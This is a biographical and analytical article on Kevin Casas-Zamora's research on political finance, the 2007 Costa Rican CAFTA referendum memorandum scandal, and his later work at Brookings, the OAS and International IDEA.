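# Kevin Casas-Zamora: from Political Finance Research and the Costa Rican Vice-Presidency to International IDEA and AI in Elections

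## Research on money in politics, to 2006

Kevin Casas-Zamora (born 1968) is a Costa Rican political scientist and lawyer. Since August 2019 he has been Secretary-General of the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA). The Stockholm-based intergovernmental organization has 35 member states and a mandate to advance democracy. He was previously Second Vice President of Costa Rica. After resigning in 2007, he worked in Washington at the Brookings Institution and the Organization of American States. In recent years he has also spoken about artificial intelligence in elections.

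Casas-Zamora began as a scholar of political finance, the money that parties and candidates raise and spend during and between campaigns. Political finance is part of the wider subject of electoral integrity, which concerns whether officials and contestants conduct an election fairly, impartially and transparently enough for people to accept the result. Much of that depends on the electoral management body (EMB), the public authority that organizes a country's elections. Costa Rica's EMB, the Supreme Electoral Tribunal (TSE, from its Spanish initials), also rules on electoral disputes.

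Casas-Zamora earned a law degree at the University of Costa Rica, a master's in Latin American government and politics at Essex and a doctorate in politics at Oxford, according to his official International IDEA profile, *Kevin Casas-Zamora*. He later taught the theory of the state at the University of Costa Rica. He also coordinated Costa Rica's national human development report, one of a series of country studies sponsored by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

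### The thesis and *Paying for Democracy*

Casas-Zamora's doctoral thesis, *Paying for Democracy in Latin America* (2002), won the Jean Blondel PhD Prize of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), an association of universities and institutes. ECPR's *Jean Blondel PhD Prize* page lists him under 2004, its earliest entry. An author biography on the bookselling site TextbookRush gives 2003, possibly because ECPR set up the prize in October of that year. ECPR's press published the book, *Paying for Democracy*, in 2005.

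Casas-Zamora studied what happens to campaigns, parties and party systems once the state starts funding them. State funding means public money, goods or services that parties or candidates receive under set rules. He compared the subsidy rules of more than forty democracies, then did archival research and interviews in Costa Rica and Uruguay, the two countries with the longest record of subsidies. Drawing on his book, *Do Political Finance Laws Reduce Corruption?* (Hummel, Gerring and Burt, 2018) reports that Uruguay introduced the world's first subsidy in 1928 and Costa Rica the second in 1956. Uruguayan politicians had worried about donors' hold over parties. In Costa Rica, winning parties had for decades paid off their campaign debts by docking the salaries of public employees, until the 1949 constitution forbade it.

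He later summarized many of the findings in *Political finance and State funding systems* (Casas-Zamora, 2008), an open overview for IFES, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems. One of the clearest is that the timing of a subsidy affects how much parties rely on private money. Uruguayan parties got half of their subsidy in cash before the election, and private financiers played a minimal part in their campaigns. Costa Rican parties got theirs afterwards as a reimbursement, so they had to borrow before the vote. Lenders therefore became important in Costa Rican politics, and they made huge profits and often gained political benefits. Neither subsidy reached the internal contests in which parties pick their candidates, where private capital, often the candidate's own, stayed decisive.

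Public funding made elections much more equal in Uruguay. The left-wing Broad Front had few business donors, and the subsidy gave it the means to challenge conservative rivals who had dominated elections for a century. By 2008 it was in government. The effect was more modest in Costa Rica because its main parties were both centrist and drew on much the same voters, but the subsidy did make it easier for politicians without close ties to the business elite to rise.

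The subsidies did not build parties that stayed active between elections in either country. Casas-Zamora found that the headquarters of the National Liberation Party (PLN), his own party and the most institutionalized in Costa Rica, spent an average of US$20,500 a month between the 1994 election and the start of the next presidential campaign. Its main rival had 7 full-time employees in January 1996, 633 in January 1998, just before a vote, and 7 again two years later. He blamed the subsidy's purely electoral design. Most West European states pay parties every year. Panama began paying half of its subsidy in annual instalments in the 1990s, and its party organizations seemed to be becoming more permanent as a result.

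The wider comparison dealt with two standard complaints against state funding. Casas-Zamora found no pattern in the membership figures to support one of them, that parties living on public money stop recruiting members. Between the early 1960s and the late 1980s, party membership as a share of the voting-age population fell by 74 per cent in Britain and 65 per cent in the Netherlands, neither of which paid direct subsidies to parties. It rose by 3 per cent in Sweden, which paid generously, but fell by about a quarter in Italy, which paid more per voter than Sweden. In Belgium, which paid nothing, it rose by a third.

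The other complaint is that subsidies freeze the party system, because the parties already in parliament write the rules. He countered with data from 17 developed democracies from 1945 to 1996, where voters switched parties more in elections with subsidies than in elections without. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because subsidies spread in the same decades in which voters were becoming less loyal anyway, so the two would have risen together even if neither affected the other. His count of new parties in Israel is more persuasive. Between 1969, when subsidies began, and 1996, 26 new parties won seats there, so the subsidy did not keep newcomers out, whatever it did for the established parties.

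In *Paying for Democracy*, Casas-Zamora also questioned whether campaign costs were rising sharply and whether television was the main reason. He did not dismiss the idea entirely, since the 2008 overview describes a "rapid increase in the costs of politics" in Europe and beyond. He was just as wary of the idea that donors buy policy. He accepted that a contribution gives the donor a chance to exert influence, and sometimes to strike a bargain, but held that political money "rarely determines political outcomes". This was a judgement on the literature, which he did not support with a measurement. It is in slight tension with his own account of the Costa Rican lenders, but the two are compatible because a financier can benefit from a campaign without dictating what the government does.

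### Three dangers, four kinds of rules

The overview names three dangers that justify regulating political money even if it seldom decides outcomes. First, unequal funds give some candidates a much better chance than others of reaching voters, which makes results less uncertain and so less legitimate. Second, contributions let rich people and groups exert more political influence than poor ones, so political power starts to mirror economic power, when one of the uses of democracy is to counterbalance it. Third, fundraising creates opportunities for officials to return donors' favours, or at the least gives officials a standing conflict of interest.

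Legislators have four kinds of instruments against these dangers.

- **Rules on sources** restrict some donations and encourage or replace others. Ceilings on individual gifts ran from US$350 per election in Israel to more than US$250,000 a year in Japan when he wrote. State funding belongs here as well.
- **Rules on spending** cap what a campaign may cost, limit particular items such as television advertising, or shorten the campaign.
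- **Transparency rules** oblige parties to report their income and expenses, sometimes with an audit and publication. Contribution and spending limits are close to useless without them, yet Sweden and Switzerland long resisted them in the name of privacy.
- **Sanctions** punish breaches of the other three. Mexico's electoral authority fined the Institutional Revolutionary Party US$102 million over undeclared money from a state-run company in the 2000 election. Very harsh penalties tend to go unused, because authorities shrink from annulling an election or dissolving a party over its accounts.

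Casas-Zamora thought that each of these could go wrong, including the ban on private donations. Suppose that a country's parties need 10 million for a campaign and get 6 million of it from private donors. If parliament bans the donations, the parties still want the 10 million to compete with their rivals, and the donors still want friends in government. Unless public money replaces the donations, much of the 6 million will still reach the parties, unrecorded, in cash or through intermediaries. He cited France before 1988 and India from 1969 to 1985, where by his account contributions "kept on flowing in singularly corrupt ways" until legislators made them legal again. He returned to the point in *The Black Box of Democracy* (2020), a speech in Gothenburg, where he said that money in politics follows a "hydraulic principle" and moves towards the empty spaces.

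Spending ceilings fail in a similar way. Britain limited what candidates could spend in each constituency and enforced the limit well, but it had no ceiling on parties' national spending until the 2001 general election. Before then, national spending grew so much that the local ceilings mattered much less, though candidates still obeyed them. Politicians in Japan, India, Colombia and several other countries ignored the ceilings. An effective ceiling can also be unfair, because a newcomer may need to spend heavily to become known, while an incumbent already gets regular news coverage.

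Casas-Zamora thought that no single rule works everywhere. Banning paid television advertising and giving parties free slots on public channels suits Western Europe, where public broadcasters are strong. In Latin America few people watch the state channels, so free time on them is worth little. Federal countries, and those where candidates matter more than parties, have many more separate campaigns to audit. Argentina passed a very strict law but left its enforcement to fewer than 20 judges in a country of about 40 million people. The amount of state funding also varies widely. By Casas-Zamora's figures for the 1990s and early 2000s, Austria paid US$16.50 a year per registered voter, Costa Rica US$1.60 and Guatemala two cents. He saw no reason to expect a subsidy as small as Guatemala's to have any effect.

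The weakness of this position is that almost any result can be made to fit it if the effect of a rule always depends on the rest of the system. In the 2020 speech he nonetheless listed measures that tend to do more good than harm in most places, including public subsidies, graduated penalties, and bans on anonymous, foreign and corporate donations. The corporate ban was compatible with his warning about France's experience because he was proposing to open another source of funding while closing that one. He also admitted that the comparative study of political finance was "still in the Stone Age" and that most people in the field, himself included, had at times prescribed more than the evidence supported.

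### Later tests of state funding

In 2005 he had been pessimistic about corruption, concluding that subsidies were "not necessarily an antidote" to dependence on private donors, and still less to shady fundraising. In the United States, for example, presidential candidates could take full public funding in return for a spending limit, and for two elections the scheme worked much as intended. Then parties learned to raise "soft money", which fell outside the federal rules, and the sums rose from US$45 million in 1988 to US$495 million in 2000. Canada's results looked better. Fewer than 500 large corporations had financed its traditional parties almost alone before 1974, but by 1993 the parties had over 222,000 individual donors. However, Canada had introduced tax credits for small gifts and strict spending limits along with the subsidy, and he could not say which of these measures had caused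 the change.

Hummel and colleagues reached a more hopeful answer in a 2018 working paper for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which country experts score political systems. They coded 154 countries from 1900 to 2012 on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law provided for party subsidies and whether the state actually paid them, and added up the answers to give each country a score from 0 to 5 for each year. They then accumulated each country's scores over time, assuming that a system works slowly and that each further year adds less, and compared the total with V-Dem's corruption index five years later. They measured each country against its own past, so lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Nigeria could not produce the result.

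Corruption fell as the subsidy systems aged. The model predicts a drop from 0.49 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a country that goes from no measures to the full set and keeps them for ten years. As a check, the same test was run on bribery of journalists, which party subsidies should not affect, and it showed no relationship.

This is better evidence than the single-year comparisons that came before it, and it does count against Casas-Zamora's pessimism, though less than one might think. V-Dem's index covers bribery and embezzlement throughout government, whereas he was writing about parties and their donors; officials may steal less while parties go on courting the rich. Hummel and colleagues also treat subsidies, regulation and enforcement as one package, because countries rarely adopt the first without the others. So their result cannot show that the money itself did the good. Their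 case study of Paraguay points the same way. After a reform in 1996, parties there had legal funds for the first time, but they also had a judge in Asunción who took reporters along when he served injunctions, and who impounded nearly 100 official vehicles and a goat in the first municipal campaign. (Casas-Zamora commented on the paper before publication, and its authors thank him.)

*Blessing or curse?* (Casal Bértoa, Horncastle and Lipcean, 2025), the fullest survey of the field since then, calls the findings inconclusive on every effect it examines, from electoral competition to corruption. On competition, it cites Casas-Zamora's book as evidence that subsidies help small parties, but also cites work finding that established parties gave themselves such large increases that newcomers gained little. Studies of corruption also disagree. One study of 27 post-communist countries linked subsidies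 of up to four dollars per vote to a 12 per cent decline in corruption about one term of office later, though the result was sensitive to the choice of model. Another, based on 2.3 million public contracts in the European Union, found that countries with more political finance rules had higher corruption risks in procurement.

Measurement is part of the problem. Many researchers record only whether a subsidy exists, which treats Guatemala's two cents the same as Austria's US$16.50, and they often rely on general corruption indices that contain little information about parties. Casal Bértoa and colleagues still made three recommendations: states should not pay so much that parties come to depend on them, should not limit the money to parties already in parliament, and should not pay all of it after the election. Casas-Zamora had already drawn the last of these lessons from the role of lenders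 in Costa Rica.

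## Vice President and planning minister, 2006 to 2007

On 8 May 2006 Casas-Zamora became Second Vice President and Minister of National Planning and Economic Policy under President Óscar Arias. It was his first political office. He had known Arias since 1995, when he worked at Arias's peace foundation, but few Costa Ricans had heard of him until he joined the presidential ticket. According to González Sandoval's 2007 press profile, *La sombra del exvicepresidente Casas*, Arias picked him for his academic record, and Casas-Zamora wrote most of Arias's speeches from the campaign onwards.

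As second vice president, Casas-Zamora had little work. The post is elected, and its only duty is to stand in for the president or the first vice president, according to The Tico Times' *High-level Resignations Rock CAFTA Campaign*. As planning minister, however, he had two large projects. The National Development Plan was a four-year strategy for keeping Arias's campaign promises, such as reducing poverty and improving health coverage, security and infrastructure. The Digital Government project was meant to use more technology to speed up public services, such as issuing passports and driving licences.

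The ministry presented the plan in January 2007. Its first year was uneven, according to Vargas Cullell's *Costa Rica* (2008), a review of the country's politics in 2007. Without needing new laws, the government made cash payments to households that kept their children in school, raised the pensions of the poorest and collected more tax, but it did not start a programme to clear about half of the country's shanty housing. Poverty fell from about 20 to 16.7 per cent of households that year, which Vargas Cullell attributes to rising earnings as well as the higher pensions. The parts of the plan that needed legislation, including a tax reform and two new ministries, never reached the assembly.

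### The trade agreement and the referendum

His time in office ended in a dispute over CAFTA, the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, which Costa Ricans call the TLC. By 2007 Costa Rica was the only signatory that had not ratified it. The government and exporters argued that jobs depended on the American market and that the country would be isolated if it stayed out. Trade unions, environmental groups and most staff and students of the state universities opposed the agreement. They objected to longer patents on medicines and to opening the state monopolies in telecommunications and insurance, which they saw as disguised privatization.

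Arias had the support of 38 of the 57 deputies in the assembly, but ratification had stalled there. He had always opposed a referendum, arguing that his election in 2006 had amounted to one, as Raventós recalls in *Balance del referendo sobre el TLC en Costa Rica* (2008). He changed his mind when a petition threatened to delay ratification past the deadline of 29 February 2008. José Miguel Corrales, a former PLN presidential candidate who opposed the treaty, had asked the TSE to let citizens petition for a vote, and on 12 April 2007 the tribunal allowed him to start collecting signatures. By Vargas Cullell's account, the petition and the vote would have taken at least 15 months, during which the assembly would have had to stop work on the treaty. A successful petition would therefore have kept Costa Rica out of CAFTA whatever the result of the vote. On 13 April Arias announced that he would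 call the referendum himself, which was much quicker. The assembly agreed, and the TSE set the vote for 7 October.

It was the country's first referendum, and the rules on money were thin. The TSE gave neither side the state funding that parties get in elections. There was a ceiling on donations of about US$8,000, but it applied separately to each company, so a rich donor could give again through every firm he owned. There was no limit on spending and no free airtime for the two sides. (On the defects of the electoral code in this field, Vargas Cullell cites Casas-Zamora's own 2005 book.)

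Ministers and the president could campaign in the referendum, which they may not do in ordinary elections, as long as they used no public money. The tribunal pointed out in *Resolución Nº 2534-E-2007* that deputies of every party, including Corrales, had supported this when they debated the referendum law (Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones, 2007). It added that nobody could offer public benefits in exchange for votes. Doing so was potentially a crime punishable by two to six years in prison, which the criminal courts would have to judge.

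### The memorandum of 29 July 2007

Casas-Zamora wrote the memorandum with Fernando Sánchez, a PLN deputy who chaired the assembly's commission on electoral reform and was a cousin of the president. They addressed it to Arias and his brother Rodrigo, the Minister of the Presidency, two days after a heated debate with the main spokesman of the No campaign. Critics later called it the "memorandum of fear". The published text, *Texto completo del polémico memorándum* (Casas and Sánchez, 2007), contains nine recommendations.

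The two men thought that Yes was losing. They wrote that the campaign was turning into a fight between rich and poor, with universities, the Church, unions and environmentalists on one side and only the government and, half-heartedly, big business on the other.

Much of their advice would fit any campaign. They wanted a strategy committee that included the president, an alliance with small businesses and cooperatives, an official statement of support from the PLN, simple leaflets, more presence on local radio and a mass rally to encourage supporters. They proposed a recess of the assembly so that deputies could campaign. They also noted that, because of a TSE ruling, state institutions could use leaflets to inform people but not to ask for a Yes vote.

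Seventy-two mayors had signed a letter offering to support CAFTA and asking for some things in return. Casas-Zamora and Sánchez wanted the government to answer it at a big public event, but they also wanted to make the 59 PLN mayors responsible for the result in their cantons, as Costa Rica's municipalities are called. Under their proposal, any mayor who lost his canton on 7 October would "not receive a cent from the government in the next three years". They also wanted local councillors to be told that their own political futures depended on the result.

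For the mass media they recommended saturation advertising, partly to "stimulate fear". They listed four fears:

- **Losing one's job.** Advertisements would show simple people in precarious situations who had lost their jobs, or might lose them, because the country had not approved CAFTA.
- **An attack on democratic institutions.** Yes should come to stand for democracy, and No for violence and disloyalty. The authors reasoned that the campaign was no longer rational, and that nobody would "die" for free trade but some people might for democracy.
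- **Foreign interference.** The campaign should loudly tie the No side to Fidel Castro and Daniel Ortega (other published quotations add Hugo Chávez). They expected this to make some people uncomfortable but to work well among "the simplest people".
- **A crippled government.** Voters should come to believe that a No victory would leave the country ungovernable, and should ask themselves who would then be in charge.

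Finally, they proposed that senior officials give pro-CAFTA talks at the largest companies. The campaign would ask the owners for a slot. Each company would then write to Casas-Zamora's planning ministry, asking for someone to speak about the ministry's National Development Plan "or something of the sort", "to cover our backs" with the TSE. The letters would have made campaign visits look like ordinary government business. With 30 officials each visiting ten companies a week, they expected to reach almost 2,500 companies in eight weeks.

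### From the leak to the vote

Semanario Universidad, the weekly newspaper of the University of Costa Rica, revealed the memorandum on 6 September. Its journalists said they had received a copy in an anonymous envelope. Luis Antonio Sobrado, the president of the TSE, called the suggestions "unacceptable" and asked the planning ministry's internal auditors to check whether anyone had carried them out, according to The Tico Times' *Leaked Memo Sparks Scandal*. On 12 September Casas-Zamora stepped aside as planning minister for the length of the investigation but remained vice president, as McPhaul reported in *Vicepresidente Costa Rica es investigado por escándalo CAFTA* (2007).

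The TSE then opened its own inquiry into whether he had broken the Electoral Code. It did so at the request of the Libertarian Movement, a party that supported CAFTA but objected to the proposed cooperation between the government and the PLN, according to The Tico Times' *Tribunal Investigates Vice-President Casas*. If the tribunal found a violation and the assembly lifted his immunity, he faced a ban of two to six years from public office.

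He resigned from both posts on 22 September, telling Arias that he did not want to "cost the government any more political capital". Arias said Casas-Zamora had been one of his best ministers, and Rodrigo Arias denied that the government had pushed him out. Sánchez gave up the chairs of two assembly commissions but kept his seat. On 7 October Yes won by 51.2 per cent to 48.1, with a turnout of 59 per cent.

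The memorandum probably lost the Yes side votes. Yes led by 56 per cent to 36 before the scandal. In a poll that the daily La Nación published on the Monday after the resignation, the two sides were nearly level, and Rodrigo Arias conceded that the memorandum had done damage. Vargas Cullell also blames the scandal for the fall, but adds that large groups of voters were changing their minds during the campaign. Because the No side was canvassing from house to house in the same weeks, through at least 150 local committees, two polls a few weeks apart are not enough to determine how many votes the leak lost.

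Yes then recovered and won. Cortés Ramos (2008), in *Los límites del referendo sobre el TLC como instrumento de participación política*, cites polls in which No was ahead until three days before the vote. He suspects that alarming news coverage changed the result. Broadcasters ran it during the final days, when the law forbids campaigning and the No side could not reply.

### Whether the government followed the advice

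The harshest critics saw the memorandum as an attack on the electoral system itself. Elizabeth Fonseca, who led the deputies of the anti-CAFTA Citizen Action Party (PAC), called it the worst thing to happen to Costa Rican democracy since 1949. The archbishop of San José, Hugo Barrantes, called it "the decalogue of anti-democracy" and was especially angry about the threat to withhold money from communities.

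Rodrigo Arias said that neither he nor the president had acted on any of the memorandum's advice. But in *Memorando se cumplió punto por punto*, an article in Semanario Universidad, Córdoba Morales reported that PAC had matched 17 points in the memorandum to things the Yes campaign had done, and that only the mass rally was still missing. The examples included an August event with 73 mayors and a full-page advertisement in La Nación, published four days after the date of the memorandum, that showed Castro, Chávez and Ortega as the faces of No. Rodrigo Arias replied that the mayors had received nothing in exchange for their support, that the PLN had backed CAFTA well before the memorandum, and that it was normal to worry about jobs. Cortés Ramos later agreed with PAC, writing that the Yes campaign had followed the advice in full.

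That goes too far, because the PLN tried to get a recess of the assembly and could not find the votes. The resemblance is also weaker evidence than PAC thought, because before 29 July the mayors had already written their letter and Arias was already visiting companies. Casas-Zamora told González Sandoval that the memorandum had come out of several meetings and other people's proposals. So the government could have run much the same campaign without taking his advice.

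Luis Guillermo Solís, a historian and former PLN secretary general who later became president of Costa Rica, thought the party was scapegoating the two authors for methods it had used for months. He said five PLN mayors had told him that party leaders threatened to cut off their resources unless they signed the letter. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, the threats began before the memorandum was written.

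### His defence and the rulings

Casas-Zamora and Sánchez apologized in La Nación a few days after the leak. They said they had written in anger after the debate, that some of the ideas were good and others evidently not, and that they had a right to be wrong in private. Casas-Zamora told González Sandoval that he had made a grave error and would have regretted the text even if it had never leaked.

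A year later, after moving to Washington, he was more combative in The Tico Times' *Fallen Veep Not Ruling Out Political Rebirth* (2008). He said there was "very little to reconcile" between the memorandum and his academic writing on democracy and campaign finance, since some of the memorandum came straight from his study of politics. He said that both campaigns had been doing most of what he proposed and that everyone knew it, and he called the reaction "an orgy of hypocrisy", above all in his own camp. He blamed the leak on a cabinet colleague and rival, whom he did not name. He had wished "countless times" that he had not written the document, and concluded that in politics one should "think a lot, say very little and write nothing". He also said he had been ready for the job intellectually but not politically or emotionally.

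He had a point about the fear campaign. Vargas Cullell found negative campaigning on both sides, and some opponents of CAFTA had warned that Americans would take the country's water and trade in human organs. But this defence does not apply to the mayors or the company letters. The No side had no public funds to withhold and no official visits it could use to disguise campaigning.

Four bodies looked into the affair, and all cleared him. The ministry's auditors found no misuse of public funds. On 30 May 2008 the TSE held that the memorandum was a private document not meant to circulate, that it was protected by freedom of expression, and that there was no evidence of harm to third parties, although Sobrado had treated it as a public document in September 2007. Óscar López, a deputy from another party, filed a criminal complaint for coercion and influence peddling. On 6 March 2009 a criminal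 court in San José found no grounds to prosecute, because the private document had been taken unlawfully and nothing showed that anyone had acted on its contents. The PLN's ethics tribunal absolved him on 10 August 2009 because the complaint rested on an illegitimately obtained document.

The criminal court's ruling matters most because it addressed whether anyone had carried out the proposals. The party tribunal's reasoning would have cleared him regardless of what he had written. None of the four bodies had to decide whether the advice was compatible with a fair campaign. In the week after the leak, the constitutional lawyer Marvin Carvajal had predicted that the consequences would be "fundamentally political and ethical".

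### The fairness of the referendum

Raventós, a sociologist at the University of Costa Rica, concluded that the referendum lacked the minimum fairness both sides needed to accept the result. The Yes side ran 1,319 television advertisements and the No side 125. Arias toured the country promising public works, and told one southern community the government would build it a big airport if it supported CAFTA. Raventós wrote that the Yes side had money and coercion, while the No side had only its members' commitment. She used the memorandum as evidence of the Yes campaign's reasoning, so she did not have to guess at its motives. In a university poll after the vote, a fifth of Yes voters said the president's position had decided their choice. Raventós considers this decisive in so close a contest, though some of these voters might have voted Yes anyway.

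Vargas Cullell was milder. He found largely the same defects in the law and wanted spending limits and a guaranteed minimum of media access for each side, but he saw nothing wrong with ministers campaigning, which governments do in referendums in all mature democracies. The formal complaints about missing paperwork concerned about 2.5 per cent of polling stations, too few to change the outcome.

He also cites a poll in which more than 70 per cent of the population thought the TSE impartial and accepted the result. In the poll Raventós used, only a third of No voters considered the tribunal independent. The two findings are compatible, since No voters were just under half of those who voted, and two-thirds of them would account for roughly the remaining 30 per cent in the first poll. The distrust was mostly among the losers, whose acceptance Raventós considers the main test of whether a contest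 was fair.

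## Brookings and the Organization of American States, 2008 to 2019

In 2008 Casas-Zamora became a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, where he was also interim director of the Latin America Initiative. He then moved to the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that observes elections at its members' invitation. *OAS Officials*, a staff list from February 2013, gives his post as Secretary for Political Affairs. He held it until June 2015, according to *Kevin Casas-Zamora Appointed Director*, the Inter-American Dialogue's press release about his next job.

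### *Dangerous Liaisons*

His main project at Brookings was *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a book he edited on criminal money in the politics of Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Bulgaria and Italy. At the book's launch, held after Casas-Zamora had moved to the OAS, Thomas Mann, a campaign finance specialist at Brookings, recalled answering "Are you nuts?" when Casas-Zamora first described the project to him. In the launch transcript, Brookings' *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), Casas-Zamora says that he had found only one earlier academic article on the subject. Scholars assumed that nobody could research it. He thought that journalists, congressional inquiries and court cases had already made a surprising amount of evidence public.

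He had long doubted that ordinary donors buy policy, but he thought criminals were different. A politician can take a businessman's money and then ignore him, but a drug trafficker can blackmail the politician or have him killed, as in Pablo Escobar's "plata o plomo" (money or lead). Businesses usually try to shape the law in their favour, whereas criminals nearly always want the authorities not to enforce it, so they need the officials who run the police and customs.

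Those officials are often local. A trafficker has little need for the minister of public security if he can pay the police chief in one port or, better still, the mayor who appoints the chief. Local campaigns are also cheaper, finance rules seldom cover them, and the press gives them little attention. Over the previous two decades, most Latin American countries had given local governments more power, which made mayors more useful to traffickers.

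Casas-Zamora gave three other reasons why the region was vulnerable. Elections had become more competitive, with opposition parties winning more than half of them between 2000 and 2010, and therefore more expensive. One of his contributors put the cost of Brazil's 2006 presidential election at about US$2.5 billion. Enforcement was dismal, and he knew of no prosecution under the political finance laws anywhere in Central America. Parties were also so weak that a candidate could win with an improvised electoral machine, which a criminal group could fund for much less money than a national party would require.

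Eric Olson, a security specialist at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, reached the same view of local politics by looking at what criminal groups need. He said at the launch that some groups protect a smuggling route and others try to control all the illegal business in a territory. Both need the cooperation of mayors and police officers, he said, while buying a presidential election is expensive and complicated.

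The reasoning is persuasive, but the size of the problem is hard to judge. Many of the best-known cases concern presidential campaigns, for example in Bolivia, Colombia and Panama. Casas-Zamora himself says that most of the evidence comes from journalists, who rarely cover local races. The shortage of local cases is therefore weak evidence against him, but it means nobody knows how many mayors owe their election to criminals.

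The Italian case shows why he wanted people to stop picturing a man in a dark suit with a suitcase of banknotes. The corruption investigations of the 1990s uncovered extensive contacts between parties and the mafia but almost no mafia donations. In the south, the Christian Democrats and the mafia had a stable bargain that made money largely unnecessary. Politicians held back the police, and the mafia used its social influence to bring in votes and limit electoral competition, sometimes even being paid by the parties to do so. In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, criminals captured public institutions directly and used public resources to fund their own and their allies' campaigns. A limit on private donations would have made little difference in either place.

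Casas-Zamora wrote the chapter on Costa Rica himself. Olson said he lost his idyllic view of the country when he learned from the chapter that organized crime had influenced presidential elections there. Casas-Zamora said that although Costa Rica had long subsidized parties, "time and again, the system broke down". He still called public funding "a necessary evil", because without it Latin American parties would depend on a very small circle of business donors, legitimate or not.

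His first remedy was to control campaign costs, above all by giving parties free airtime and banning paid advertising. People in Costa Rica kept telling him that advertising took 80 per cent of campaign spending, but he found in his research that it was close to 10 per cent. Reopening party branches nationwide every four years was a large expense. If other countries are similar, an advertising ban would leave most campaign spending in place, and he conceded that it would not solve the whole problem. He also wanted parties to meet the same anti-money-laundering obligations as companies, and investigators to have access to parties' bank and tax records.

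He stopped short of supporting a lifetime ban on candidates with criminal records, which he considered a perpetual punishment. He said that if voters knowingly choose a crook, "it's their call".

### Election observation at the OAS

Casas-Zamora joked at the launch that he was "less frank now" than before he joined the OAS, and he declined to say whether Paraguay's new president worried him. His secretariat worked at the request of governments. It observed elections and also helped with civil registration, cooperation between parliaments and the prevention of social conflicts, according to his successor's *Message from the Secretary for Strengthening Democracy*.

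He ran the observation missions, which had begun to examine political finance shortly before he arrived. The observers assessed whether a country had adequate laws on campaign money and the necessary regulations, and whether anyone enforced them. They did not try to detect illegal donations, which was a job for national authorities.

The Honduran general election of 24 November 2013 shows how a mission worked. After the government invited the OAS to observe, the OAS Secretary General chose Enrique Correa, a former Chilean minister, to lead 82 experts and observers from 23 countries. The OAS signed agreements with Honduras to protect the mission's independence. The mission's first members arrived in July to observe candidate registration and the certification of the electoral roll, and a mobile team toured the country from October. Specialists studied the law, the technology and campaign finance,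 while other observers went to all 18 departments for the vote. Some stayed until the electoral tribunal declared the final results in December. The mission then published its findings, promised a report to the OAS Permanent Council and planned a return visit to follow up on its recommendations.

In the OAS's *Informe Preliminar de la Misión de Observación Electoral de la OEA* (2013), the observers criticized Honduras's rules on campaign money, concluding that the law did not allow a fair and transparent contest. The tribunal lacked the legal powers and the funds to audit the parties, which reported only occasionally and in part, so the law's penalties had no effect. One improvement was that the tribunal and the parties agreed to give every party equal free access to state media.

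The observers were much more positive about the vote itself and considered the final results reliable. But Xiomara Castro, the candidate of the new left-wing party Libre and wife of the toppled president Manuel Zelaya, rejected the outcome and demanded a recount. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that she would not accept the result until her party could enter the tribunal's computer system. Officially, she won 28.8 per cent of the vote and the governing National Party won 36.8 per cent. CEPR's *Honduran Elections Marred by Violence*, an opinion column from a Washington think tank, cites observers' reports of fraud and vote buying, and reports that the National Party bought other parties' representatives at polling stations.

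The OAS's own findings gave her some grounds for suspicion. Its experts had audited the new system for transmitting results and reported, four days before the vote, that the tribunal had rehearsed it without all its functions and with too little data. On election night the system transmitted only 64 per cent of the tally sheets, and about 24 per cent of the sheets needed a special count because polling staff had filled them in wrongly.

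The allegation about party representatives matters more, because the mission treated their presence as a safeguard. It found representatives of the main parties at no fewer than 95 per cent of the polling tables it visited. But it also criticized the practice of giving parties credentials with no name on them, which had led to accusations that people were trading them. If National Party supporters sat at the tables with another party's credentials, the mission's count is weak evidence of that safeguard.

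European Union observers also saw serious signs of this trade, but still judged that the voting was transparent and the count reflected the voters' choices. Their stronger reason for trusting the result, given in the EU Election Observation Mission's *Declaración Preliminar* (2013), was that every party could check the figures against the transmitted tally sheets. With a gap of eight points, large-scale changes to the count should have left traces in those sheets. However, tally sheets cannot show whether a party paid people for their votes, and the same observers called the campaign opaque and unequal.

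The OAS mission left the remaining complaints to the Honduran courts. It also recommended that the tribunal stop commenting on the winner before counting every sheet, and that randomly chosen citizens replace party members at the polling tables. After the next presidential election, in 2017, OAS observers found so many irregularities that they could not be certain of the result. Casas-Zamora had left by then, but their finding suggests that OAS approval was not automatic.

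### *The Cost of Democracy*

In July 2015, a month after leaving the OAS, he published a policy brief with Daniel Zovatto, International IDEA's regional director for Latin America. Much of the argument was older, and an early version had come out in 2010, as they explain in their longer book, *The Cost of Democracy* (2016).

In *The Cost of Democracy*, Casas-Zamora and Zovatto (2015) describe five risks: illegal money, donors who buy influence, grossly unequal contests, weaker parties, and a loss of public faith in regulation when the rules fail. They write that media companies, whose broadcasting licences the government regulates, may be the largest donors in some countries because they give favoured parties discounts on advertising.

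Casas-Zamora and Zovatto's most striking evidence that money does not decide elections comes from Peru. In 1990 the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa outspent Alberto Fujimori by 56 to 1 and lost. They think some spending hurt him. The party system had almost collapsed, and each advertisement made Vargas Llosa look more like the establishment that Fujimori was attacking. They also point to the Broad Front's victories in Uruguay from 2004 and the Citizen Action Party's in Costa Rica in 2014.

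A few wins by the poorer side cannot show how often the richer side wins. Casas-Zamora and Zovatto also accept that a candidate with no money may be unable to compete. In Mexico, where one party had governed for decades, a generous subsidy introduced in 1996 helped the opposition compete before it won the presidency in 2000. The evidence fits the narrower claim that candidates need enough money to reach voters and gain less and less from additional money.

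For this reason they worried more about how money was distributed than about the total. They also repeated Casas-Zamora's doubt that campaign costs were rising sharply. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his statement at the book launch two years earlier that more expensive elections were one reason criminals were getting into politics.

The advice on enforcement draws on failures, including those in Argentina and Casas-Zamora's own country. In Argentina, the winner of the 2003 presidential election reported spending one dollar. In 1996 Costa Rica required parties to disclose their private donations, but the law did not clearly authorize election officials to check the accounts or specify who was responsible for a violation. Irregularities affected all the major parties in the 2002 campaign, and the legislature did not fix the law until 2009, when it strengthened the TSE's powers.

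Casas-Zamora and Zovatto therefore wanted each campaign to have a named finance officer responsible for its accounts, and the electoral authority to have the power and staff to make random inspections. Media companies should disclose their prices and discounts, and the public should be able to see each party's main sources of income. They again favoured graduated penalties, since almost no Latin American country outside Mexico applied the criminal penalties in its laws. They advised reformers to proceed gradually and to make use of scandals, because established parties rarely change rules that suit them unless there is a scandal.

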